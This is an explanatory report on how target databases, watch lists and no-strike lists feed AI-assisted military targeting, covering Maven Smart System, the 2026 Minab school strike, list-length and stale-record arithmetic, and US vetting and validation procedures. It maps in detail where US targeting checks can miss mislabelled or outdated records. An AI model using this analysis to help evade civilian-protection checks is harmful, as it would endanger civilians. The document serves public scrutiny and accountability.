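# Oversight of target lists and reference databases in AI-assisted targeting

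## What does it mean for a targeting system to work from a list?

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, when, and with which weapon. Much of it starts from files that intelligence agencies keep on bases, radar sites, bridges and people for years before a war. The staff who plan strikes draw on those files once the war begins. Border agencies and banks similarly check travellers and customers against government lists of names. In all these settings, software now does much of the searching and comparing. Some of it uses artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means programs that have learned from examples to recognise objects, faces or text.

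A target database is a standing collection of intelligence records on places, units or people. A target list, which news reports often confuse with a database, contains only the places or people that staff have proposed or approved for attack in a particular operation. A record is one item in a database or list, with its label, source and dates.

### One target, from record to strike

Suppose that in 2012 an analyst looking at satellite images of a coastal town sees trucks carrying missiles into a walled compound. The analyst creates a record with the coordinates, the label "naval missile storage", the image the label is based on, and the date. Nothing more happens until a war starts fourteen years later.

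Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several of them into four phases, and the compound passes through each. Commanders first set their aims, for instance to stop attacks on shipping. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Software is used most at this stage. It searches the database for missile stores near the shipping lane, compares each record with newer images and radio intercepts, and sorts the results by importance, which puts the compound near the top.

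The proposed target should then go through two checks. Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind it is accurate, including whether the compound still holds missiles. Validation checks whether the force may lawfully attack the target under its orders. An officer approves the strike. In the third phase a ship fires at the coordinates, and in the fourth analysts study new pictures to judge the damage and may put the compound back on the list. Blanchard and Bruun note that the phases overlap in practice and that a decision to use force can originate well before the mission. In this imagined case, the decision goes back to one analyst's entry in 2012.

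### Lists for acting, lists for sparing, and libraries

A target list marks things for action. So does a watch list, which names people whom officials should detect, search, question or stop when they encounter them. For example, when a border officer scans a passport, a listed name brings up an instruction to hold the traveller. Sanctions lists do the same for payments. Every such list has inclusion criteria, the rules for who or what may go on it, even if nobody has written them down.

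A no-strike list has the opposite purpose. It records protected places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, which planners must keep off their target lists. An enemy depot missing from the target database survives, whereas a hospital missing from the no-strike list is still protected by law but triggers no warning on the planner's screen.

Other collections contain no instructions, only pictures or measurements that software uses to identify things. A library of radar signals, for example, lets a missile distinguish one air-defence radar from another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claims to have gathered 10 billion images of faces, including 2 billion from Russian social media, and has offered its service to Ukraine. A reference database is any stored set of records with which software compares new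 data, and a single system may use several. Software at a checkpoint can compare a face with a library to get a name, then compare the name with a watch list to determine whether the guards should stop that person. If the library links the face to the wrong name, the guards could stop the wrong person even when the watch list is accurate.

### Bad matches and bad records

Matching is the step in which software compares new data with stored records and scores how similar they are. If a score is above a set threshold, the software reports a match or proposes a target. Suppose the checkpoint camera scores each face from 0 to 100 for its likeness to a stored photograph. With the threshold at 95, it might report two people in a day. At 80, it might report forty, including a wanted man whom the stricter setting missed and many strangers who look like someone in the stored photographs. Each of those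 strangers is a false match, meaning a reported match between a record and a person or thing that is not the one recorded. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and raising it reduces false matches at the risk of missing more targets.

No match threshold can catch a stale record, one that was once true but no longer is. Suppose the navy left the walled compound in 2019 and a fishing cooperative moved in. The software still reports a strong match because the walls, roof and coordinates haven't changed. It has correctly matched the place in the record, but the record's label is now wrong. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays an account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, who trace the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 to a record that the military had failed to update.

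Software can help find stale records if somebody uses it to check them. Former US officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers usually recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision, software that analyses images, to compare old and new satellite pictures for changes. The comparison therefore depends on a person already having a doubt, and a reviewer who looks only at the old file has little reason to have one.

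### Matching against a list and writing one

Public debate about AI and targeting tends to conflate two uses of software. In the first, people have written the list, and software finds the listed things in new data or sorts the entries. In the second, software searches raw data and proposes new entries. The imagined compound is an example of the first, while Israel's Lavender system, which gives people risk scores and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack, is an example of the second.

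A strike in Syria in 2019 shows the second use on a small scale. During the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into military intelligence, picked out a vehicle that the Americans watching the area had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that the vehicle carried three farm workers on their way home, and that two of them died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Nobody had noticed the vehicle before, so it can't have been on a target list, and an audit of the target database would not have caught the error.

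Wood and colleagues want researchers and officials to stop arguing about "AI" in general, largely for this reason. They separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and consider the second group more fraught because it lets people hand over the choice of whom to kill. They concede that both kinds can make the same mistakes with the same severity. If a building is mislabelled in an intelligence product, a person can still add it to a target list, and the same strike can follow.

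Ranking falls between the two uses. Software that only sorts a list adds no entries, but if staff have time to examine only 200 of 2,000 records, the sorting determines which 200 they see. It can then affect who gets attacked as much as writing new entries would, even though a person wrote every record.

### The person who approves

In most of these cases the software is a decision-support system, which sorts information and proposes options while a person makes the formal decision. Blanchard and Bruun divide the functions of such systems into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting troop movements, for example) and recommending an action. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It also relies on stored information, namely target profiles that its makers or users load beforehand. A false identification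 by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has told the United Nations that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law of war and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

A person who reviews the machine's output may not add a real check, because people tend to accept such output without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of error that automation bias produces. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when an officer approves the fishing cooperative because it ranks high. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the planner sees no warning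 of a no-strike site and does not look for a hospital. Earlier research cited in the paper found more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reliable system can therefore lead people to check too little to catch its rare mistakes.

Their own experiment gives some reason for optimism. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a target in an imagined scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. The researchers suspect military training explains the gap but say they cannot prove it. The result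 also comes from volunteers taking a survey, with a median time of 12 minutes, in conditions very different from an operations room with hundreds of targets waiting. People can also wrongly reject a system's correct output. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it.

### The Maven Smart System

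The Maven Smart System is the US military's targeting and command software, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort through drone video faster than human analysts could. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons are near it, how far away each one is, and how much time and fuel it would need. An algorithm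 ranks these options. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches its effect.

Commanders can also have Maven generate target lists by criteria such as "radar station" or "missile battery" and rank the targets by strategic importance, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In late 2024, Maven gained its first language model, Anthropic's Claude, which let users ask questions in plain English. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 and has turned to other suppliers.

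Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference covered in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and it has replaced six to ten older systems.

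Maven's largest test was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. By the White House's 8 April count, they had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 arms-industry targets.

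Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" these strikes and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) also gives a more modest figure, weeks to hours, for coordinating targeting in the region. He gave no figure for how long a person spent on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small".

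The totals also do not separate targets that people had recorded before the war from those that software found during it, and accounts of the opening strikes differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti's sources said that fixed sites were on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that AI was mostly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets. O'Connor reports that in July the head of Central Command warned Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", which fits their account, since a list built up in advance would be expected to run down. The most likely reading is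 that on the first day software mostly sorted old records and matched them with weapons. However, this reading relies on officials and former officers who spoke anonymously, and by late November the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into Minab.

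## How much of what the system does comes from the list?

If US software mostly sorted old records on the first day of the war with Iran, analysts had settled many of that day's targets years earlier, when they wrote the records. Several scholars of law and technology argue more broadly that lists shape what governments do in ways officials rarely notice, and that part of this effect comes from the list format itself, whoever compiles the list. Much of this is interpretation, but some of it can be tested with simple arithmetic.

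### The argument that lists govern

*Introduction* (de Goede, Leander and Sullivan, 2016), the opening essay of a journal issue on the politics of lists, starts with the format of a list. Researchers usually study the people who compile a list or the criteria they apply. To make a list, somebody must first divide the world into separate items of one kind, which the essay calls making a "cut". A list also has no narrative. An intelligence report on the walled compound could explain that one analyst saw trucks on one morning and inferred that they carried missiles. The database entry is just "naval missile storage", and it looks as reliable as an entry based on ten years of surveillance.

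De Goede and colleagues use the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida as one of their examples. Speculative allegations look like established facts once officials have turned them into list entries. The list also puts scattered local groups side by side, which makes them look like one coherent worldwide organisation. De Goede and colleagues think such lists are hard to challenge because outsiders can't see the guesswork behind the entries.

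In *Global Governance Through the Pairing of List and Algorithm*, the legal scholar Fleur Johns (2015) treats the joining of lists to software as a form of law, one that seems to be displacing other legal forms at the global level in fields from conservation to counter-terrorism. For example, a border officer can enforce a match by holding a traveller even though no court has ruled on that traveller's case.

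The list shapes what software does, and software also helps shape the list. Johns (2014), in *The Turn to Data Analytics and International Law*, an earlier statement of the argument, describes how governments that nominate people for the Al-Qaida list must indicate how each person is associated with the group. Part of that information often comes from software that trawls public sources. Other software at banks and borders then uses the finished list. In 2008, after litigation, the UN added short summaries of its reasons for each listing, which Johns calls "more bedtime story than reasoned justification".

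Johns is also sceptical of the obvious fixes, such as clearer criteria, a right of complaint or the removal of wrong names. These rely on whoever notices a mistake being able to redraw the line that caused it. But a software designer may never learn whom a line has harmed, and an official who sees the harm may not understand the code. Johns does not think every such list is bad, and notes that lists help states carry out agreed norms.

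Her claim is about the pairing, so it only partly supports the idea that the list alone governs. The field has since moved further from the list itself. *Global Governance by Data* (Johns, Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche, 2026) is about the wider data infrastructure.

### Do such databases keep growing?

The third argument, made by Jutta Weber in *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases* (2016), is that data mining, the search for patterns in large stores of data, pushes targeting databases to grow. Her main case is the "disposition matrix", a database in which the Obama administration merged the separate kill lists of the CIA and the military. Data mining works by correlation, so more data yields more links between people, and more links yield more suspects.

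Weber (2024), in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence"), restates the argument and adds that analysts set very broad search criteria because they fear missing a suspect. This puts more names on the lists and leads to more misidentifications. Searches of the matrix often ran two or three steps out from a known suspect. If each person had 50 contacts and none overlapped, two steps would take in 2,550 people, most of them presumably relatives, colleagues and shopkeepers.

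The US terrorist watch list fits this account. According to Weber, it has grown to about two million people, doubling in six years. We can't tell from the growth alone whether the database or the policy caused it. Reason's *US Plans for Ever-Growing "Kill List"*, a 2012 news item on the matrix, reported that the government expected to keep adding names for years, which sounds like a policy that officials had chosen.

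There is also evidence that a unit's habits can drive what its targeting system produces. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) draws on six months inside the headquarters of a US special operations task force in Iraq, which carried out more than 200 raids in that time. Lindsay found that the task force's information system amplified the preferences of the naval special forces community. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, reads his study as showing a bias towards raids at the expense of informed dealings with local people.

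Lists of military sites need not grow, as the nearly exhausted US target list for Iran shows. Weber's argument therefore seems strongest for lists of people, where each suspect leads to others, such as relatives.

### A perfect matcher and a wrong record

Suchman also distinguishes two questions that claims of accurate targeting tend to merge: whether the weapon hits the designated target and whether the designation was right. She argues that no improvement in hitting targets can fix a wrong designation. The distinction applies to both kinds of list.

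Suppose a target database holds 1,000 sites, 25 of which are now civilian, and a force strikes every site its software finds. Software that finds 80% of the listed sites leads to 800 strikes, about 20 of them on civilian sites. Software that finds every listed site leads to 1,000 strikes, 25 of them on civilian sites. The share of wrong strikes is 2.5% in both cases, but better matching leads to about five more of them.

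This assumes that nobody rechecks the sites before the strikes. If so, the errors in the list are the minimum, and any matching mistakes add to them. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, takes a similar view of the Minab school bombing, which he traces to choices people made over many years.

### Longer lists and false matches

A list can also cause errors when every record on it is correct. Whenever a camera scans a passer-by, the software may compare that face with every face on the list, and each comparison carries a small risk of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards agency, sets out the resulting formula:

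expected false matches = people scanned × list length × false-match rate per comparison

Suppose a border post scans 100,000 people a day against a list of 10,000, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100 million comparisons. These figures are invented too. The post makes a billion comparisons a day, which produce 10 false matches on average. If officials double the list to 20,000 names, the average rises to 20, even with the same software, cameras and travellers.

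Suppose that 9 people who really are on the list also pass through that day and the software finds them all. The share of alerts that are right is then 47% with the shorter list (9 of 19) and 31% with the longer one (9 of 29).

The fall depends on the assumption that none of the added people turn up at the border. If they turned up as often as the original 10,000, the post would find 18 listed people among 38 alerts. Twice as many strangers would face questioning, but the share would still be 47%. Lengthening the list therefore reduces the reliability of alerts most when the people added are less likely to turn up than those already on it. Broad criteria of the sort Weber describes would tend to add such people.

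The effect is much larger with a less accurate matcher. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, Daugman describes a system that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 when it compares two samples. That may be good enough to check a person against a single passport photo. If the system searches a list of 200 people, a stranger has an 18% chance of matching someone on it. With 2,000 people the chance is 86%, and with 10,000 a false match is practically certain. Daugman concludes that a system searching a list of N people must be roughly N times better than one checking a single identity.

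The calculation can also start from a tolerable error and give the maximum list length. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) derives the largest number of users a database can have while maintaining a given level of security against attackers who try to pass as any one of them. At the invented border post, a manager who would accept no more than 10 false matches a day could not let the list exceed 10,000 names.

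NIST cautions that the formula may not apply to a significant minority of search algorithms, because they do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Some of them keep the rate of false alerts steady as the list grows. Only a trial with the real list will show the false alert rate for those systems.

The other caution is that the choice of names on a list, as well as the list's length, affects how many travellers are wrongly stopped and partly determines who they are. Suppose everyone on the 10,000-name list comes from one region, half the travellers do too, and the software confuses only people from the same region. The post would then expect 5 false matches a day instead of 10, and all 5 would be travellers from that region. Real software also confuses people from different regions, so the difference would be smaller.

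### How records go stale

The example of 25 civilian sites among 1,000 assumed the number of wrong records. A standard formula can estimate that number from how often the sites change and how often somebody checks them. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, derives it for stored copies of web pages, which go out of date when the originals change. Records of buildings go out of date in the same way.

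Suppose that listed sites turn civilian at a rate of r a year, at random and independently of one another, and that reviewers check each record against the real site every T years. The chance that a record is still right t years after its last check is e^(−rt). Averaged over the whole interval between checks, that chance is (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). The rest of the list is stale:

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

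For small values this is close to half of r times T, because a typical record is halfway between two checks. At an invented rate of 0.5% a year, or 5 sites in every 1,000, a check every ten years leaves about 2.5% of the list stale at any moment, or 25 sites in 1,000. A check every year leaves 2 or 3. Without any checks, the number keeps rising and reaches about 68 after fourteen years, the age of the imagined compound's record.

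How reviewers choose which records to check also matters. In the ten-year example, they check 100 of the 1,000 records each year in a fixed order, so each record is checked once every ten years. If they made the same number of checks but picked records at random each time, some records would go unchecked for decades and others would be checked twice in a year. Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for random checks gives about 48 stale sites, nearly twice as many as with the fixed order. *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) gives the same formulas for both cases. An agency that checks records only when somebody needs them may do even worse, since nobody may need the record of a quiet site until a war begins.

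The model has weaknesses when applied to buildings. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested their assumption of random, independent changes on pages from 270 websites over four months. Military sites probably change in clusters, as when a navy closes a base and hands over every building in it. The average over many years might be the same, but the errors would arrive in batches and be concentrated in a few towns. A check in the formula also means comparing the record with the site as it is now, so rereading the old file and signing it off does not count. The 0.5% is a guess, which an audit of a random sample of records could replace with a measurement.

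A stored location is nearly useless for a target that moves. If a missile launcher moves once a day on average and analysts update its record once a week, the recorded position is right only about 14% of the time. That fits the former US officers' account of AI's main role in the Iran war.

### Threshold, ranking, pace and people

The border post's false-match rate of 1 in 100 million depends on a threshold that somebody set. When the list doubles, the operator can raise the threshold until the rate falls to 1 in 200 million, which brings false matches back down to 10. If the stricter threshold finds only 7 of the 9 listed people, then 7 of 17 alerts are right, or 41%. That is better than the 31% at the old threshold but worse than the 47% with the shorter list, and two wanted people get through undetected. The list is the same at both thresholds, so the difference between 31% and 41% comes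 entirely from the operator's choice.

Ranking can matter even more, because the same list with the same errors can lead to very different numbers of wrong strikes. Suppose a database holds 2,000 sites, reviewers check a tenth of them each year in a fixed order, and sites turn civilian at the same invented rate of 0.5% a year. About 49 records are stale. The force has time to strike only the 200 sites at the top of the ranking. If the ranking is unrelated to the age of the records, about 5 of the 200 will be civilian. If the software puts the most recently checked records first, the expected number is 0.5, and if it puts the longest unchecked first, it is about 9. Ranking by strategic importance does not by itself prevent these errors, because a stale record keeps the importance the site had when the label was true.

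Human vetting can prevent as many errors as years of database maintenance. In the earlier example of a database of 1,000 sites, 25 of them stale, 2 or 3 stale records get through if the people who vet targets catch nine out of ten. A yearly review of the whole database achieves the same result without vetting.

How good that check can be depends on the pace of strikes. Suppose 20 reviewers work ten hours a day. If the force strikes 100 targets a day, each target gets two hours of a reviewer's time. If it strikes all 1,000 in one day, each gets 12 minutes. If the reviewers then caught only three in ten stale records, 17 or 18 civilian sites would be hit instead of 2 or 3. Nobody has published measurements of how much detection falls in a targeting cell when reviewers have less time, so the size of this drop is a guess, but there is little doubt that detection would fall.

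Commanders set the pace, both directly and through the incentives they create. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, quotes an Israeli analyst who likened the work to a factory where staff are "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In such an office, a reviewer who removes a doubtful record from the list lowers the count. Automation can add to the pressure. Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) argue in *Tracking and Targeting* that shorter time frames and more complicated information networks leave less room for questions.

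They also raise a more basic objection to the claim that lists govern targeting. They write that targeting rarely starts from positively identifying an individual, and much more often from profiles and categories. CIA drone strikes, for example, shifted over time from named people to people whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Pattern-based strikes depend on how a suspicious pattern is defined and on the judgement of whoever applies that definition.

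Their opening case is a US helicopter attack in Baghdad in July 2007. The crew mistook two Reuters journalists' cameras for weapons and opened fire. When a van stopped to pick up a wounded man, the crew reported a black vehicle of a type they associated with insurgents, got permission to attack, and fired on it. The van was blue, and two children were inside. Ethan McCord, a soldier who reached the scene, later said that the rules at the time allowed troops to attack anyone they felt threatened by.

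## How does a place get onto a US military target list, and what should keep it off?

The helicopter crew in Baghdad picked their targets in minutes. US forces call this dynamic targeting and use it mostly for targets that turn up during the current day's operations. A building that analysts have known about for years should go through deliberate targeting, a slower process in which staff complete a fixed series of steps before anyone schedules a strike. The fullest public account of those steps is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction from the country's most senior officers to all US commands. Later editions may differ. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, describes a newer version of the companion instruction on no-strike lists as classified.

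### What a record contains

A building's file starts in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs as the national store of finished intelligence about foreign forces and infrastructure. Every building has an identifying number, coordinates for its centre and a five-digit code for its function. The identifying number has one part for the whole installation and a suffix for the individual facility, so a missile store and a barracks on the same naval base would share the first part but have different suffixes. Function code 43410 means a hospital, and 49610 means a non-military primary or secondary school. Staff can search the database by function code, so a record with the wrong code turns up in the wrong searches even if its written description is accurate.

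A Pentagon programme assigns each subject to a "responsible producer", an office of specialists that approves the basic facts about a site. Normally only that office can create, change or delete them. A targeting officer who notices that a missile store has become a fishing cooperative has to send the office a change request. Targeting staff write other parts of the record themselves, such as why the site matters to the enemy. Restricting who can change the basic facts should stop people from altering them to suit a plan, but it also means that the person who first notices a change often can't correct them.

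Each comment in a record opens with a date, and the analyst should choose a level of confidence. If the analyst doesn't, the software enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". De Goede and colleagues argued that a list hides the guesswork behind its entries. MIDB records can include that guesswork, but people who use only the name and the code can miss it. In the instruction's sample record of an imaginary hilltop site, the description mentions "a possible TV-rebroadcast station" and a "probable" radio site, but the function field contains only "Communications Relay Center".

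### The eight steps

A record in MIDB is not yet a target. The staff of a joint force, which combines several services under one commander, take it through eight steps.

| Step | Who does it | Required for a planned strike? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nominate the place for development | Any combatant command, military service or agency | Yes |
| 2. Review the file | The joint force's staff, as an independent quality check | Yes |
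| 3. Vet the intelligence | Intelligence agencies, at the joint force's request | No |
| 4. Validate the target | The commander or a senior officer acting for the commander, with legal advice | Yes |
| 5. Put it on a list | The joint force's staff, following the validating officer's decision | Yes |
| 6. Nominate it for attack | The command's staff and its air, land, sea and other forces | Yes |
| 7. Rank it against other targets | A working group, with the commander's approval | Yes |
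| 8. Keep it up to date | The joint force | Yes, but each command sets its own time limit |

Between the first two steps, staff build a target folder. They begin with what the place is, where it is and what it does, then add a physical description, how the site serves the enemy, the expected effect of losing it, and the sources for this information. They must also note any civilian sites nearby. They can't leave that field blank, but they can enter "none identified at this time", which doesn't show a later reader how hard anyone looked. Staff usually choose the weapon and exact aiming point only after validation.

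### Vetting is optional

In the third step, the joint force asks the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, whether the record describes the place correctly. Each agency agrees, agrees with comments, disagrees or abstains. The agencies normally have ten working days to review a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours if the request is urgent. If an agency doesn't answer, staff must not count that as an abstention and must tell the officer who validates the target.

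The sample record shows what vetting can catch. The CIA and DIA agree with the description of the hilltop site, and the National Security Agency abstains. The imagery agency also agrees, but notes that an "unidentified area" in a 2008 picture is a recreation area, which planners should treat as a place where civilians could be harmed. The fictional vote is dated April 2012, when the picture was almost four years old.

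Vetting can miss stale records because the agencies judge the folder and the intelligence behind it. If the newest item in the compound's folder is the 2012 image of trucks carrying missiles, all four could truthfully agree that it shows a missile store. An agency with no reporting of its own should abstain, so apparent agreement may also rest on a single source.

In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders skip vetting but advised against it because this could significantly increase the risk. Their *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main US doctrine on targeting, instead described vetting as "an optional process" for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. It warned commanders against vetting everything because this would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the difficult cases. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, vetting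 every target would have meant 17 batches of 20 each day. The agencies could have voted on many fixed sites years earlier, but those votes would not show whether the sites had changed since.

Rationing vetting makes sense if staff can tell in advance which targets are risky. A possible command post in an apartment block is obviously risky, but the compound does not look risky because its record lists it as "naval missile storage" and includes no sign of civilian use. A commander following the 2018 doctrine would therefore have little reason to send it for vetting. Even if an agency voted against the target, the commander could still order the strike.

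### Validation and the lists

During validation, lawyers and operations staff check that attacking the place would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when troops may use force. Their judgment depends on how the place is labeled. A legal adviser who reads that a compound stores anti-ship missiles will usually conclude that US forces may attack it.

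A validated target goes on the joint target list if no special conditions apply to attacking it. Otherwise it goes on the restricted target list with the conditions attached, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult the CIA first. Both lists contain places that the commander considers valid military targets, but approval at this stage covers only planning.

When an operation approaches, the air, land and sea forces pick targets from the two lists and nominate them for a set period, such as a day of air operations. A working group merges the nominations into the joint integrated prioritised target list (JIPTL). The air component normally drafts it, and the joint force commander approves it, which makes the targets valid for attack. If there are more targets than the available aircraft and missiles can attack, staff draw a cut line to show how far down the ranking they expect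 to get.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also advise commanders to consider the wider effect before removing a target from the list, because removing one can undermine the plan for the rest. This is reasonable when, for example, planners must knock out every radar covering a route before bombers can use it. But it also gives staff a reason to hesitate to remove a doubtful entry.

The table describes a planned strike in good conditions. During a crisis, US forces may attack targets that nobody has fully developed or vetted, though they should check them against a standing list of sensitive places. Commanders may also adapt validation and listing to their timetable, as long as authorised officers approve the targets. A planned strike still requires approval by a validating officer and approval of the final list, but neither step requires a fresh look at the site.

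### What should keep a place off

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the commander of each regional headquarters is responsible for a no-strike list. Protected places fall into two categories. The more sensitive one includes schools, hospitals, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps, and the other includes houses, markets, theatres and most power stations.

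Staff can start the no-strike list by searching MIDB for a core set of protected codes. They must compare it with the target lists whenever one of them changes, and check every target against the latest version before an attack. This works well when the database has a correct record for the protected place, but it is a weak check on a mislabelled building. If the only record of a school carries the code for a missile store, the school will turn up in a search for targets but not in a search for schools. Comparing the two lists reveals no conflict, because both rely on the same incorrect record.

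Other rules should bring in information from outside the database, though they help only after somebody has noticed the protected place. Allies, diplomats and other government departments can report protected places, and the instruction tells commands to expect reports by phone, fax and email as well as through the official system. A command may list a place before verifying it if the place is at risk. A protected building inside a military base needs its own record, outline and code, and planners must assume it has a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise.

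The order in which analysts search for protected places therefore matters. They should use existing target lists to decide where to look first, which would take them to the area around the imagined compound. If there is no target list or other designated area, they work through cities in order of importance, starting with the national capital and ending with towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

The instruction also has a procedure for protected places that lose their protection. If soldiers turn a school into an arms store, staff add a second record with a military code. If the building shows no sign of becoming a school again after 12 months, the command should work with the analysts to delete the school record, and the analysts should keep the site under review. A building that changes from military to civilian use has to go through the ordinary nomination process, so again someone must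 first notice the change.

The last check before a strike is the collateral damage estimate, which predicts harm to civilians and civilian property. Analysts work through five questions:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there protected places or civilians within reach of the weapon?
- Would another weapon or method reduce the harm?
- How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
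- Would the harm be excessive compared with the military gain, and does a higher commander need to decide?

If the expected casualties exceed a limit in the rules of engagement, the decision may go up to the defense secretary or the president.

The estimate mainly covers a target's surroundings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first question in the 2015 edition because identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. That analyst would count the families in the houses beside the compound but probably not the fishing workers inside, because the rules for counting civilians inside a target apply to sites that the military has marked as having both military and civilian uses.

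### How old can a record be?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require each joint force to set a maximum age for the intelligence behind the targets on its lists. When a target's intelligence passes that age, staff must tell the officer responsible for validation and take the target off the list. It should go through vetting and validation again before returning. This is the strongest protection against stale records in the process, but the Joint Chiefs' instruction doesn't specify an age. Each command chooses its own limit and may put it in a war plan or an order, which outsiders rarely see.

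If nobody has looked at the compound since 2012, the time limit determines when it comes off the list. A five-year limit removes it in 2017, two years before the navy leaves. With a fifteen-year limit, it is still listed as a valid target in 2026, seven years after the fishing cooperative moved in.

Commands should review the target lists attached to war plans at least every three years. If each review included a new look at every site, and 0.5% of records became wrong each year (an invented rate), the formula for stale records would leave only 7 or 8 wrong records in 1,000. But the rule is about lists, and its stated consequence is that staff delete or archive old ones, which they can do without checking the sites.

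Images used for a collateral damage estimate have a much shorter limit. They should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander agrees and there is no sign of change nearby. According to a footnote, this is not a standard for refreshing records in the database. The rule could still expose a stale record by accident, if the analyst checking the neighbouring houses notices fishing nets in the missile store's yard.

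Staff should also monitor listed targets continually, but they should send one back for vetting only if they have observed a significant change in its function. If nobody is watching a quiet site, a change there would not lead to new vetting. Under the rules for sharing out target work, planners should also assume that the programme that assigns analysts to maintain military intelligence may suspend or delay its work in a crisis, when commanders are most likely to need the records.

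The doctrine requires commands to keep targets current, and an officer who follows all of it should catch most stale records. But a command can comply even if its time limit is long or no one outside the command knows what the limit is. Officials trace the Minab strike to a stale record.

### The old database and its replacement

The condition of MIDB affects how much of this updating gets done. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the database was more than 20 years old and could no longer meet demand. It lacked room for all the information that forces needed and had no records on areas such as cyberspace. People had to do much of the updating by hand, and the system could not use machine learning. MIDB also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems, so a wrong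 label could reach many people besides the targeting staff.

In 2018, DIA began work on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Its designers wanted it to take in data automatically, track forces as they moved, flag anomalies and draw on public sources. These features could help with stale records. For example, a system that compared the compound's record with local business listings might flag that a fishing cooperative had the same address. Whether the record was then corrected would depend on what data the system received and whether an analyst acted on the warning.

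When GAO reported in November 2020, MARS was still an experimental research project. DIA had released the first of five planned modules that May, with only basic functions. MARS and MIDB were to run in parallel for several years, and DIA planned no major upgrade to MIDB during that time. Military officials told the auditors that they had to keep MIDB running because targeting depended on it.

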